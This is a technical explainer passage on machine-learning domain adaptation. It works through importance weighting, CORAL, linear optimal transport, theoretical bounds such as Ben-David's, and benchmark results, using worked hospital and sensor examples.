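Overlapping support is still not enough. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) gives an example in which the variance of the weights grows sharply as the training data become narrower than the deployment data. If both are normally distributed with the same mean, and the deployment data have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared weight can be calculated exactly. The effective share of the sample is the inverse of that average. It is 83% when the training standard deviation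 is 0.8, 63% at 0.75 and 18% at 0.71. Below 0.707 the average squared weight is infinite, so the share tends to zero as the sample grows, even though both distributions cover the whole real line.

Practitioners limit the damage by capping the largest weights or shrinking all of them towards 1. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for both. A common way to shrink the weights is to raise them to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the two weights in the hospital example become 1.58 and 0.79, and the effective sample size rises from 640 to 900. This also weakens the correction, so patients with low pressure make up a third of the weighted sample rather than half. The best power depends on the noise and on how badly the model fits, among other things, so Zhang and colleagues fit the model with several powers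 and average the results.

The weights can also change which features a model uses. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) consider a manufacturer who must choose a device's sensors before knowing where customers will use it. Their method lets every weight vary within a set margin around 1 and discards only sensors that a sparse linear model would ignore under all such weights.

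### Changing the readings

A feature map replaces each deployment input x with m(x) and passes the result to the old model. (Many methods instead move the training data towards the deployment data and fit a new model.) As Lalou and colleagues write it, the assumption is

P_dep(y | x) = P_train(y | m(x))

Matching the input distributions is a way to find m when there are no labels, but the equation doesn't require them to match after the move. Matching also assumes that the true values have the same distribution in training and deployment. If a hospital's monitors read too high and its patients are also sicker, the correct map leaves the two input distributions different.

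The hospital table shows what happens when each remedy is applied to the wrong shift. At the hospital with changed monitors, 10% of readings are low instead of 20%. Importance weighting would halve the weight of the training patients with low pressure, but the refitted score would make the same predictions as before, 60% for low readings and 10% for normal ones. Because 16% of the patients with "normal" readings die there, the refitted score would be as wrong as the old one.

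Now suppose an operator aligns the readings at the covariate-shift hospital, where half of the patients really have low pressure. Alignment raises all the readings until only a fifth count as low. Of every 1,000 patients, 300 with low pressure now count as normal. The score gives them a 10% risk of death, but their true risk is 60%, assuming they are as ill as the other 200 patients with low pressure. The mean squared error rises from 0.165 to 0.240.

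### The same inputs, two explanations

The straight line fitted to x² on [0, 1] is x − 1/6. If the deployment readings are spread uniformly over [1, 2], subtracting 1 from each gives them the same distribution as the training data. Whether this improves the predictions depends on where the readings came from.

Suppose first that the inputs really are larger and y is still x², which is pure covariate shift. Without alignment, the line's predictions are too low by 1 on average. Alignment lowers every prediction by another 1, and the mean squared error rises from 1.339 to 4.339.

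Suppose instead that a faulty sensor adds 1 to every reading. The true inputs still lie in [0, 1], so y = (x − 1)², where x is the reading. Without alignment, the predictions are too high by 1 on average. Alignment lowers them by 1, which removes this bias and reduces the error from 1.006 to 0.0056, the same as in training.

The dilemma remains even with a better model. A quadratic fitted to the same training data recovers x² exactly, and the table shows its error next to the straight line's.

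| Model | Inputs | Error if inputs are truly larger | Error if the sensor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | As read | 1.339 | 1.006 |
| Line | Moved by −1 | 4.339 | 0.0056 |
| Quadratic | As read | 0 | 4.333 |
| Quadratic | Moved by −1 | 4.333 | 0 |

In both columns, the unlabelled data are readings spread evenly between 1 and 2. A procedure that uses only these readings and the training data must treat both cases the same way, however sophisticated it is and however many readings it collects. Moving the inputs corrects the quadratic's predictions in one case but ruins them in the other, so the predictions will be wrong in one case whether or not the procedure moves the inputs. A single labelled example would show which case applies here, because a reading of 2 comes with an outcome of 4 in one case and 1 in the other. A technician could also find out by testing the sensor on an object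 of known size.

The two causes can also occur together. If the sensor adds only 0.5 and the true inputs have moved to [0.5, 1.5], the readings again cover [1, 2]. Full alignment, which subtracts 1, reduces the quadratic's error from 1.65 to 0.65. Subtracting 0.5 would reduce it to zero, but the readings alone give no reason to choose 0.5 over 1.

Lalou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they knew the type of shift. They generated two-dimensional data with two classes, each in one or more clusters, and compared seven weighting methods with six that map one dataset onto the other. The table gives the range of accuracies for each group of methods, and its last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on labelled deployment data.

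| Simulated shift | No adaptation | Weighting | Mapping | Trained on deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.88 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.92 |
| Label shift | 0.85 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.93 |
| Conditional shift | 0.66 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.82 |

Under conditional shift, every mapping method beat every weighting method, and the best ones did as well as training on deployment labels. Under covariate shift and label shift, every mapping method did worse than no adaptation. Weighting was safer but helped little, even under covariate shift, which it is meant for. Lalou and colleagues attribute this small benefit to their flexible classifier, which could fit both regions at once. With a linear classifier, weighting improved results significantly.

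### What theory can guarantee without labels

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might help an algorithm predict accurately in deployment: P(y|x) is unchanged, the two input distributions are similar, and some simple classifier does well on both datasets. They proved that no algorithm without deployment labels is guaranteed to predict accurately in deployment when P(y|x) is unchanged but only one of the other two assumptions holds.

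One of their examples shows how weak the covariate-shift assumption can be. In it, 1,000 training points, all labeled 0, alternate along a line with 1,000 deployment points, all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both datasets. The input distributions are also nearly the same by any coarse measure, since any interval contains almost equal numbers of each kind. Yet a rule that predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and makes no errors in training, gets at least 999 of the 1,000 deployment points wrong.

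Labels rarely alternate like this in practice. We can exclude the example by assuming that nearby inputs have similar labels, but this assumption is separate from covariate shift. When there are many features and exact matches are rare, every prediction depends on it.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that the algorithm has no way to distinguish, where importance weighting greatly improves the predictions in one task and badly harms them in the other. Their examples leave gaps in the training support, but they note that a tiny amount of training data in those gaps would not change the result. The identity behind importance weighting would then still hold, but a sample of realistic size may contain none of the few examples that should get enormous weights.

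### The Ben-David bound

A positive result needs an assumption about the labels, and the best-known one states it as a separate term. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that sort cases into two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that the fitting procedure can choose from, such as all straight-line boundaries. Then for every classifier h in H,

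deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d + λ

Here, error means the share of cases in the whole distribution that h misclassifies. The labelled training data give a good estimate of the first term on the right.

The term d is a distance between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs in H, is ½ d. Changes in the inputs that never affect whether two classifiers in H agree do not increase d, so it can be much smaller than a general-purpose distance such as total variation. In practice, an analyst can estimate d without labels by training another classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and calculating an approximate distance from its error rate. If this classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is zero.

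When d is estimated from samples, the bound must include an allowance for sampling error, which can be large. For linear classifiers with nine features and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.57. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, a bound with an allowance this large is of little use for predicting the error rate. People use it mainly as a guide to what an adaptation method has to achieve.

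The last term, λ, is the best joint error. Try every classifier in H on both distributions, add its training error to its deployment error, and take the smallest sum. Call the classifier that achieves it h*. The proof uses h* as an intermediary:

1. If h is wrong on a deployment case, then either h* is wrong on it or h disagrees with h*. The deployment error of h is therefore at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment.
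2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree in training.
3. If h and h* disagree on a training case, one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement in training is therefore at most the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the training error of h, ½ d, and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

λ includes an error rate on deployment data, so nobody can compute it without deployment labels. If λ is small, some classifier in H does well on both training and deployment data. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both, and minimizing training error can't be relied on to find a good one for deployment.

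Many alignment methods, including DANN, are designed to reduce the first two terms of the bound for a network's internal features. The bound also applies to those features, but λ is then defined for classifiers that use the transformed inputs, and the transformation can increase it. The x² example shows a similar effect with squared error instead of classification. The quadratic fits both datasets perfectly before alignment, under true covariate shift. After alignment, a moved input of 0.5 has the outcome 0.25 in training and 2.25 in deployment. No function of the moved input can predict both outcomes, and the two mean squared errors of any such function sum to at least 2.17.

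Other versions of the bound replace λ but have the same difficulty, because their terms still depend on the deployment labelling rule. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses the average difference between the true labelling rules in the two places. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to include a similar quantity, the error of one place's labelling rule on the other place's data, in a family of bounds. These terms are easier to interpret than λ, and they vanish if P(y|x) is the same in both places. If a method transforms the features, P(y|x) has to be the same for the transformed features, which does not follow from its being the same for the original ones.

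### Perfect alignment, entirely wrong predictions

Zhao and colleagues built a small example in which one classifier can predict both datasets perfectly before the features are aligned, but not after. The training inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 0 up to −1/2 and label 1 above it. The deployment inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 at 3/2 and above. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors on either dataset, so λ is zero for any set of classifiers that includes it.

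A piecewise affine transformation adds 1 to inputs up to 0 and subtracts 1 from inputs above 0. It moves the training inputs from [−1, 0] to [0, 1] and the deployment inputs from [1, 2] to the same interval. The two distributions are then identical, so every distance between them is zero.

The labels have moved along with the inputs. Training cases now have the label 1 in the upper half of [0, 1], while deployment cases have it in the lower half. The two labels are opposite at every point except the boundary at 1/2, which has zero probability, so any prediction is right for one dataset and wrong for the other. The training and deployment errors of every classifier therefore sum to 1, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier that is perfect in training is wrong on every deployment case. Without alignment, a rule fitted to the training data that predicted 1 above −1/2 would have been wrong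 on only half of the deployment cases.

An alignment can succeed in this example. The map 1 − x sends the deployment inputs onto the original training interval, [−1, 0], but reverses their order, and the original training rule then classifies every deployment case correctly. If the map x − 2 is used instead, the inputs land on the same interval in their original order, and the rule misclassifies every case. Both maps match the distributions perfectly, so choosing the correct one requires information that the inputs do not contain.

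### When the share of positive cases differs

In the counterexample, half the cases are positive in both places. If the shares differ, some error after perfect alignment becomes inevitable, and Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound for it. Write JS(P, Q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are in base 2. It is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of an equal mixture of the two distributions, minus the average of their separate entropies. Its square root, d_JS, is a proper distance. The bound is

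training error + deployment error ≥ ½ (d_JS between the labels − d_JS between the features)²

where "features" means the features after the transformation. It holds for problems with two classes in which the features fully determine the label and one classifier handles both datasets after the transformation. It also requires the distance between the label distributions to be at least as large as the distance between the transformed features. Using a separate transformation for each dataset does not avoid it.

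Suppose that 50% of training cases and 80% of deployment cases are positive. An equal mixture of the two is 65% positive and has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The separate entropies are 1 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.861. The divergence is the difference between 0.934 and 0.861, which is 0.073. If alignment is perfect, the distance between the features is zero, and the two errors must sum to at least half of 0.073, or 0.037.

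A simpler argument gives a much stronger lower bound on the errors. After perfect alignment, the classifier receives the same distribution of inputs in training and deployment, so it labels the same share of cases positive in each. If that share is 50%, it must be wrong on at least 30% of the deployment cases, and if it is 80%, on at least 30% of the training cases. A share in between splits the 30 points between the two, so the two error rates always sum to at least 0.30, eight times the Jensen–Shannon figure. If alignment is imperfect, the minimum is 0.30 minus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions of the transformed features.

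The same reasoning applies to predicted probabilities. After perfect alignment, the mortality score predicts an average risk of 20% at every hospital, as it does at the training hospital. At the covariate-shift hospital, 35% of patients die, so the score would be 15 percentage points too low on average.

Alignment can fail even when training and deployment have equal shares of positives. In the counterexample, the shares are equal and both lower bounds are zero, but the true sum of the errors is 1.

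Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images. They trained DANN to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the digits occur in different proportions. In the four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the deployment images rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training images kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern if the network continues to align the features after it has removed the harmless differences. Ordinary overfitting to the training images could produce a similar curve, so the experiment doesn't prove the explanation. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires labels for the deployment images.

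### Aligning each class separately

If a different mix of classes is the problem, an obvious response is to align positives with positives and negatives with negatives, and let the mix differ. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, developed this idea after extending the lower bound to any number of classes. Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that there are transformed features z = g(x) for which

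P_train(z | y) = P_dep(z | y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift requires the original features of each class to have the same distribution in training and deployment. The generalised form requires this only after some transformation of the features, so the original inputs can look completely different. For instance, handwritten 7s might have similar outlines in two collections whose images differ in every pixel.

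Under this assumption, a classifier's training and deployment errors sum to at most twice its highest error on any one class in the training data. This guarantee is useful only if that highest error is small. Features that are constant across all inputs also satisfy the assumption, but they are useless for prediction.

Without deployment labels, nobody can align the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues first estimate how common each class is in deployment, then weight the training classes to match, and then align the deployment features with the weighted training features. The estimate comes from the classifier's own predictions. If low blood pressure serves as a prediction of death, the training hospital's records show that it flags 60% of those who die and 10% of those who survive. If a share p of the patients at a new hospital die, the share it flags there should be

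0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

At the label-shift hospital, the test flags 30% of patients, which gives p = 40%, the correct death rate. The training patients who died then get a weight of 40/20 = 2, and the survivors get 60/80 = 0.75. With more classes, the calculation inverts the matrix that records how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class. The inversion fails if the matrix is not invertible, as when a test flags patients who die and patients who survive equally often. It is unstable if the matrix is close to non-invertible, so the method uses a constrained least-squares fit instead.

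The same formula gives wrong answers when its assumption, that P(x|y) stays the same, is false. At the covariate-shift hospital, 50% of patients have low pressure, so the formula implies a death rate of 80%, but the true rate is 35%. At the hospital with the changed monitors, 10% of readings are low, so the formula implies a death rate of zero, but the true rate is 20%. P(x|y) has changed for the recorded feature at both hospitals, so the method would first need a transformation that undoes the change.

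Matching the weighted distributions does not by itself prove that each class has the same distribution of transformed features in training and deployment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that it does under a clustering assumption, which requires each class to occupy its own region of the transformed feature space and that region to be the same in training and deployment. Zhao and colleagues' example violates this assumption because the classes swap regions. A classifier that is perfect on the aligned training data labels half of the deployment cases positive, the same share as in training, so the estimated class weights are all 1 and the weighted distributions match exactly. Every deployment prediction is wrong, but no check that works without deployment labels reveals the errors.

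In easier settings, the approach works better than alignment that ignores the classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added their weights to DANN and two similar methods, and all three improved, especially when the class proportions differed greatly between training and deployment. The clustering assumption is plausible for digits, which a good classifier can separate almost completely, but much less plausible for hospital mortality, because one patient may survive and another die even if their records are identical.

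Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting*, apply the idea to counting people or cells in images. A new camera may show denser crowds than the training images did, and making all the features look alike would tend to erase the density that the model is supposed to measure. Their method instead aligns foreground with foreground and background with background across the training and deployment images. It uses the model's own predictions to identify the foreground in deployment images. They prove that errors in this step change the alignment objective by an amount at most proportional to the error rate. A few errors therefore do little harm, but a shift that makes the predictions worse also makes these errors more common.

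On one large shift in weather and crowd density, Liang and colleagues' approach reduced the average counting error of an existing model from 216.3 to 90.5. That version aligned artificially altered copies of the training images and used no deployment images, so the result supports aligning within categories but doesn't test the guessed categories. For the version that does use deployment images, they give a bound on deployment error like that of Ben-David and colleagues, but with a training error, a distance and a best joint error for each category. Calculating each best joint error still requires deployment labels.

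*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (Imani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the classifier and leaves the features unchanged. It builds on the observation that in many datasets the labels vary mainly along the few directions in which the features vary most. After a shift, unlabelled deployment data show which directions those are. The method penalises a linear classifier for relying on directions in which the deployment features vary little, and removes the corresponding penalty that comes from the training data. If the deployment data are a rotated copy of the training data, for example, the classifier can rotate to match. In tests on pairs of digits from MNIST and USPS, the method still performed well when one of the two collections had very unequal class sizes, but a DANN-style method did not.

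The method requires the labels to follow the high-variance directions in deployment as well as in training, but it does not require a small best joint error. Imani and colleagues found that in seven of ten labelled datasets, fewer than ten directions captured nearly all the variation in the labels that a linear model could explain. In XED, an English text dataset, this took 231 of 769 directions. Checking whether a new deployment meets the requirement takes labels from that deployment.

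## How is an affine map between two datasets computed?

The best-known alignment methods compute an affine map from the mean and covariance of each dataset, without using any labels. Write m₁ and Σ₁ for the mean and covariance matrix of the training features, and m₂ and Σ₂ for those of the deployment features. A map x → Ax + b gives the training data the mean and covariance of the deployment data if

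AΣ₁Aᵀ = Σ₂ and b = m₂ − Am₁

With more than one feature, infinitely many matrices A satisfy the condition on the covariances, and the methods differ mainly in which one they use. The choice of A then determines b.

### Matching each feature separately

The simplest method gives each feature its own scale and offset. If a feature has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ in training, and μ₂ and σ₂ in deployment, the map is

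x → μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − μ₁)

Swapping the subscripts gives the map from deployment back to training. Suppose blood pressure averaged 120 in training, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new hospital's monitors report 1.1 times the true pressure plus 10. If its patients resemble the training patients, the readings average 142, with a standard deviation of 22. The map back to training is 120 + (20/22)(x − 142), which turns a reading of 164 into 140, the true value. Normalisation layers can apply the same formula to a neural network's internal features.

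Standardizing each feature does not change the correlations between features. Heart rate and blood pressure, for example, can rise together in one dataset and vary independently in the other, even when every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) introduced CORAL (correlation alignment) to correct such differences.

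### Which dataset should move?

Moving deployment inputs towards the training data, so that a frozen model can use them, requires only the mean and covariance of the training features. A hospital could do this even if the model's vendor will not share the patient records used for training.

Mapping the labelled training examples and refitting the model requires access to those examples. For ordinary linear regression, this gives the same predictions as mapping the deployment data and keeping the original model, because refitting the coefficients exactly undoes any invertible affine map. Predictions from other models can differ. For example, a decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so a map that mixes features changes which rules it can learn easily.

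Sun and colleagues report that moving the training data worked better in their experiments. They suggest that a classifier trained on the moved data benefits from both the training labels and the structure of the deployment data. Most published tests of alignment refit the model in this way, so they give only indirect evidence of how well alignment works with a frozen model.

### CORAL

CORAL works in two steps. Whitening multiplies the training features by Σ₁^(−1/2), which gives every feature a variance of 1 and removes all correlations. Recolouring then multiplies the result by Σ₂^(1/2), which introduces the variances and correlations of the deployment data. Together they give

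A = Σ₂^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. Substituting A into AΣ₁Aᵀ gives Σ₂, as required. The original method has no step for the means because Sun and colleagues standardise the features first.

If some features are nearly redundant, Σ₁ is close to singular and its inverse square root has very large entries. Sun and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix to both covariance matrices, which also weakens the alignment. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1 in training, and 1 and 4 in deployment. Exact CORAL multiplies the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 2. With the identity added, the factors are 0.63 and 1.58, so the transformed training data have variances of 1.6 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 4. In two of Sun and colleagues' image tests, accuracy hardly depended on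 how much of the identity they added.

In its first tests, CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7% over 12 transfers between four collections of object photographs. The largest gain, from 56% to 86%, came when a classifier trained on photographs from a digital SLR camera was used on webcam images. On product reviews, CORAL raised accuracy only from 76.7% to 78.0%, but three methods more complicated than CORAL did worse than no adaptation.

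### The linear optimal transport map

Optimal transport looks for the map that turns one distribution into another with the least movement, measured here as the average squared distance that a point travels. Between two normal distributions the answer is affine. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, give it as

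T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

This A is always symmetric and positive definite, so it stretches or squeezes the data along perpendicular axes and never rotates or reflects them. The data need not follow a normal distribution. If an affine map with a symmetric positive definite matrix takes the training data to the deployment data, the formula recovers that map.

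CORAL and optimal transport give the same matrix when the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes, as diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) do. Otherwise the two methods' matrices differ a little. Suppose the training covariance is diag(4, 1) and the deployment covariance is the same matrix rotated by 45 degrees, so that both features have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The table shows three maps that match the deployment covariance exactly.

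| Map | First row of A | Second row of A | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.77, 0.33 | 0.33, 1.44 | 0.94 |
| CORAL | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.25, 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Turn by 45 degrees | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.93 |

An affine map takes much less data to estimate than an unrestricted one. Flamary and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated affine map shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in each dataset, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For an unrestricted transport map with d features, they cite a rate of n^(−1/d). With ten features, halving that error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

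Restricting the map further reduces the amount of data needed. In one test, the deployment data were 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with artificial motion blur. The general linear map needed about 1,000 images from each dataset to work well. A version restricted to applying the same blur everywhere in the image recovered the blur filter surprisingly well from ten.

### A stretch or a quarter turn?

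Take the training covariance diag(4, 1) and the deployment covariance diag(1, 4) again, with both means at zero. Suppose the two features come from a two-axis vibration sensor. One possible explanation is that a technician changed the gain of each channel, which halved the first reading and doubled the second:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁/2, 2x₂)

Another is that someone remounted the sensor at a right angle, which is a quarter turn:

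(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Both maps turn diag(4, 1) into diag(1, 4). If the readings follow a normal distribution, the two explanations produce the same deployment distribution.

The labels distinguish the change of gain from the quarter turn. Suppose that a machine is faulty whenever x₁ is positive. After the change of gain, the first deployment reading still has the sign of x₁, so the rule "faulty if the first reading is positive" remains correct. After the quarter turn, x₁ appears as the second reading, and the first is −x₂, which is unrelated to the fault. An operator who assumes a change of gain when the sensor has turned will diagnose faults correctly half the time.

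These are two of infinitely many possibilities. Every matrix of the form

A = Σ₂^(1/2) Q Σ₁^(−1/2)

matches the covariance, where Q is any rotation or reflection. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, describe the same freedom in whitening a single dataset. CORAL sets Q to the identity. As *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) explains, the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) is the only symmetric one, and it keeps the whitened data as similar as possible to the original.

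Optimal transport selects the stretch because its average squared movement is (½)² × 4 + 1² × 1 = 2, compared with 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 for the quarter turn. Flamary and colleagues acknowledge that several maps are possible in theory and justify choosing the one of least effort as "a sound approach often found in nature". This choice is reasonable for gains and offsets that drift, because a change of gain is a symmetric positive definite map. It fails for a remounted sensor, two swapped columns or a reversed sign. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the correct map reverses the order of the inputs, optimal transport would select x − 2, which gets every case wrong. When features are correlated, the selected map also depends on their units of measurement, which determine what counts as a small movement.

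Flamary and colleagues prove that, if the data changed by such a map and every example kept its label, the old model combined with the estimated map approaches the best possible deployment accuracy as the datasets grow. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues because the form of the map is an extra assumption. Flamary and colleagues ran a simulation that satisfies this assumption by design, multiplying ten features by a random symmetric positive definite matrix and adding 10 to half of them. Accuracy was 50% without adaptation and approached the optimum with the map.

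One simulation by Lalou and colleagues flips the deployment data along a diagonal. An affine map can undo the flip, but neither CORAL nor linear optimal transport can produce that map. Accuracy was 0.19 without adaptation and 0.18 with either method, while a classifier trained on labeled deployment data reached 0.98.

### Location-scale maps

A location-scale map gives each feature its own scale and offset, as moment matching does, but it can be fitted to more than the mean and variance. One way is to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance defined earlier. With scales w and offsets b, one for each feature, the quantity to minimise is

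(average k between moved training examples) − 2 × (average k between moved training and deployment examples)

where a moved example is w ⊙ x + b, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The average similarity within the deployment data is also part of MMD², but w and b do not affect it. No formula gives the minimum directly, so an optimiser has to search for it.

Minimising MMD has an advantage over moment matching when the mix of cases has changed. For example, a laboratory value might be close to 0 in healthy patients and close to 10 in ill ones at both hospitals, while the share of ill patients rises from 20% in training to 40% in deployment. The mean then rises from 2 to 4 and the standard deviation from 4 to 4.9. Moment matching therefore moves the two training groups from 0 and 10 to about 1.6 and 13.8, even though the measurement has not changed. With a kernel that is near 1 within a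 group and near 0 for values more than one unit apart, MMD² is 0.08 if the groups stay where they are and 1.20 after moment matching, so minimising it leaves the groups in place, which is correct. With a very wide kernel, MMD mostly compares the means and this advantage disappears.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) covers the harder case where both the class proportions and the distribution of features within each class change, and corrects for this by reweighting and transforming the training examples. A follow-up by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, looks for combinations of features that have the same distribution within each class in both datasets after a location-scale transformation, and estimates the new class proportions at the same time.

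A location-scale map cannot mix features, so it rules out the quarter turn. With 100 features, it also has only 200 numbers to estimate, compared with 5,150 for linear optimal transport. *Towards Backwards-Compatible Data with Confounded Domain Adaptation* (2022) recommends affine or location-scale maps for sensor readings, genomic sequencing and financial data, on the grounds that the shifts in such data are typically simple even where the relation between inputs and outcome is not.

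### Non-linear aligners

Some optimal transport methods match individual examples instead of computing one formula for all. They compute a transport plan, a table of how much weight each training example assigns to each deployment example, chosen to minimise total movement. Each training example then moves to the weighted average of the deployment examples it is matched to. Because the plan must account for every deployment example, a change in class proportions forces it to match some examples of one class to examples of the other. In Lalou and colleagues' simulation of label shift, the three methods of this kind were the least accurate of the six mapping methods.

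In *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues change only the features that seem corrupted. They train random forests to tell the two datasets apart, remove the features that the forests rely on most, and repeat until the forests can no longer separate the datasets. They then replace the values of the removed features. This suits data from a machine with one or two broken sensors. But a feature can also differ between the datasets because the population has changed, and replacing its values would then erase real information.

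Deep methods train a network to classify the training examples and to align its internal features at the same time. DANN does this with an adversary, a second classifier that tries to tell the datasets apart. Deep CORAL adds a penalty for differences in covariance, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives as

(1/4d²) × (sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices)

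where d is the number of internal features. For diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4) the penalty is 18/16, or 1.125. Another approach, from *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, leaves a pretrained network's features unchanged and learns a second network that carries the training features onto the deployment ones.

Each of these methods has settings that must be chosen without deployment labels. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of how people rate images, tunes DANN so that the adversary's accuracy is about 50%. But a network that has swapped the classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, can also meet this criterion.

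### How much do these maps help on real data?

SKADA-Bench, by Lalou and colleagues, is the broadest test of these maps. It compares 20 shallow methods, which work on fixed features, and seven deep ones, although its text mentions only three. The real data are eight classification datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals, which form 51 pairs of training and deployment data. The team split each pair five times into parts for fitting and testing, then split each fitting part again to choose the settings without using deployment labels. They tested each shallow method against no adaptation with a paired Wilcoxon test, which compares two methods split by split.

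All the mapping methods moved the training data and refitted the classifier. The table shows their accuracy, with a dash where a method did not finish or did not apply. "Plan" is the best-ranked of the three transport-plan methods. It discourages moves that put training examples of different classes in the same place.

| Data | No adaptation | CORAL | Linear transport | Location-scale, MMD | Plan | Trained on deployment labels |
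|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 31 classes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | – | 0.89 |
| Objects, 65 classes | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Digits | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Product reviews | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Phishing sites | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | 0.89 | 0.97 |
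| Brain signals | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Linear transport and CORAL never did worse than no adaptation in these averages. Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy was 65% without adaptation, 69% with CORAL and 71% with linear transport, compared with 87% when training on deployment labels. Linear transport therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between no adaptation and training on deployment labels. It also had the best average rank of all the adaptation methods, 4.1, followed by CORAL at 5.1, while no adaptation ranked 10.7. Lalou and colleagues recommend both methods, along with two other linear ones, as safe defaults when the type of shift is unknown.

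The more flexible maps raised accuracy more on some datasets but lowered it on others. The location-scale map raised accuracy on newsgroup posts by 38 points, but lowered it on product reviews by 7 points and on brain signals by 5. Its result for mushrooms appears to cover only one of the two transfers. The simplest transport plan reduced accuracy on phishing sites from 0.91 to 0.84. Accuracy on product reviews had little room to improve, since even training on deployment labels added only 3 points.

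The brain signals are the closest case to a drifting sensor. Electrodes recorded nine people as they imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, and a classifier trained on each person's first session was tested on their second. CORAL improved accuracy for eight people and left it unchanged for the ninth. It recovered seven of the nine accuracy points that training on second-session labels would have gained. The person and the task stay the same between sessions, so much of the shift may come from the recording.

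One of the two tabular datasets separates mushrooms by stalk shape, and the other separates websites by whether their URL uses an IP address. Because neither resembles clinical or industrial data, they are weak evidence about how the method would perform there.

The choice of classifier also affects how much harm a wrong map does. In the simulation of pure covariate shift, linear transport lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 0.80 to 0.77 and that of XGBoost from 0.89 to 0.72. XGBoost was already accurate in both regions, so its accuracy could fall further. In the simulation where the features had really moved, linear transport raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points with every classifier tested.

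Deep methods did better on images and worse on brain signals. Deep CORAL raised accuracy on digits from 0.85 to 0.93, but its network was already far better than the shallow classifiers before alignment. On brain signals, Deep CORAL's accuracy stayed at 0.54 and DANN's fell to 0.41, while linear transport on hand-designed features reached 0.61. The deep results come from a single split of the data, without significance tests.

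### The cost of tuning without labels

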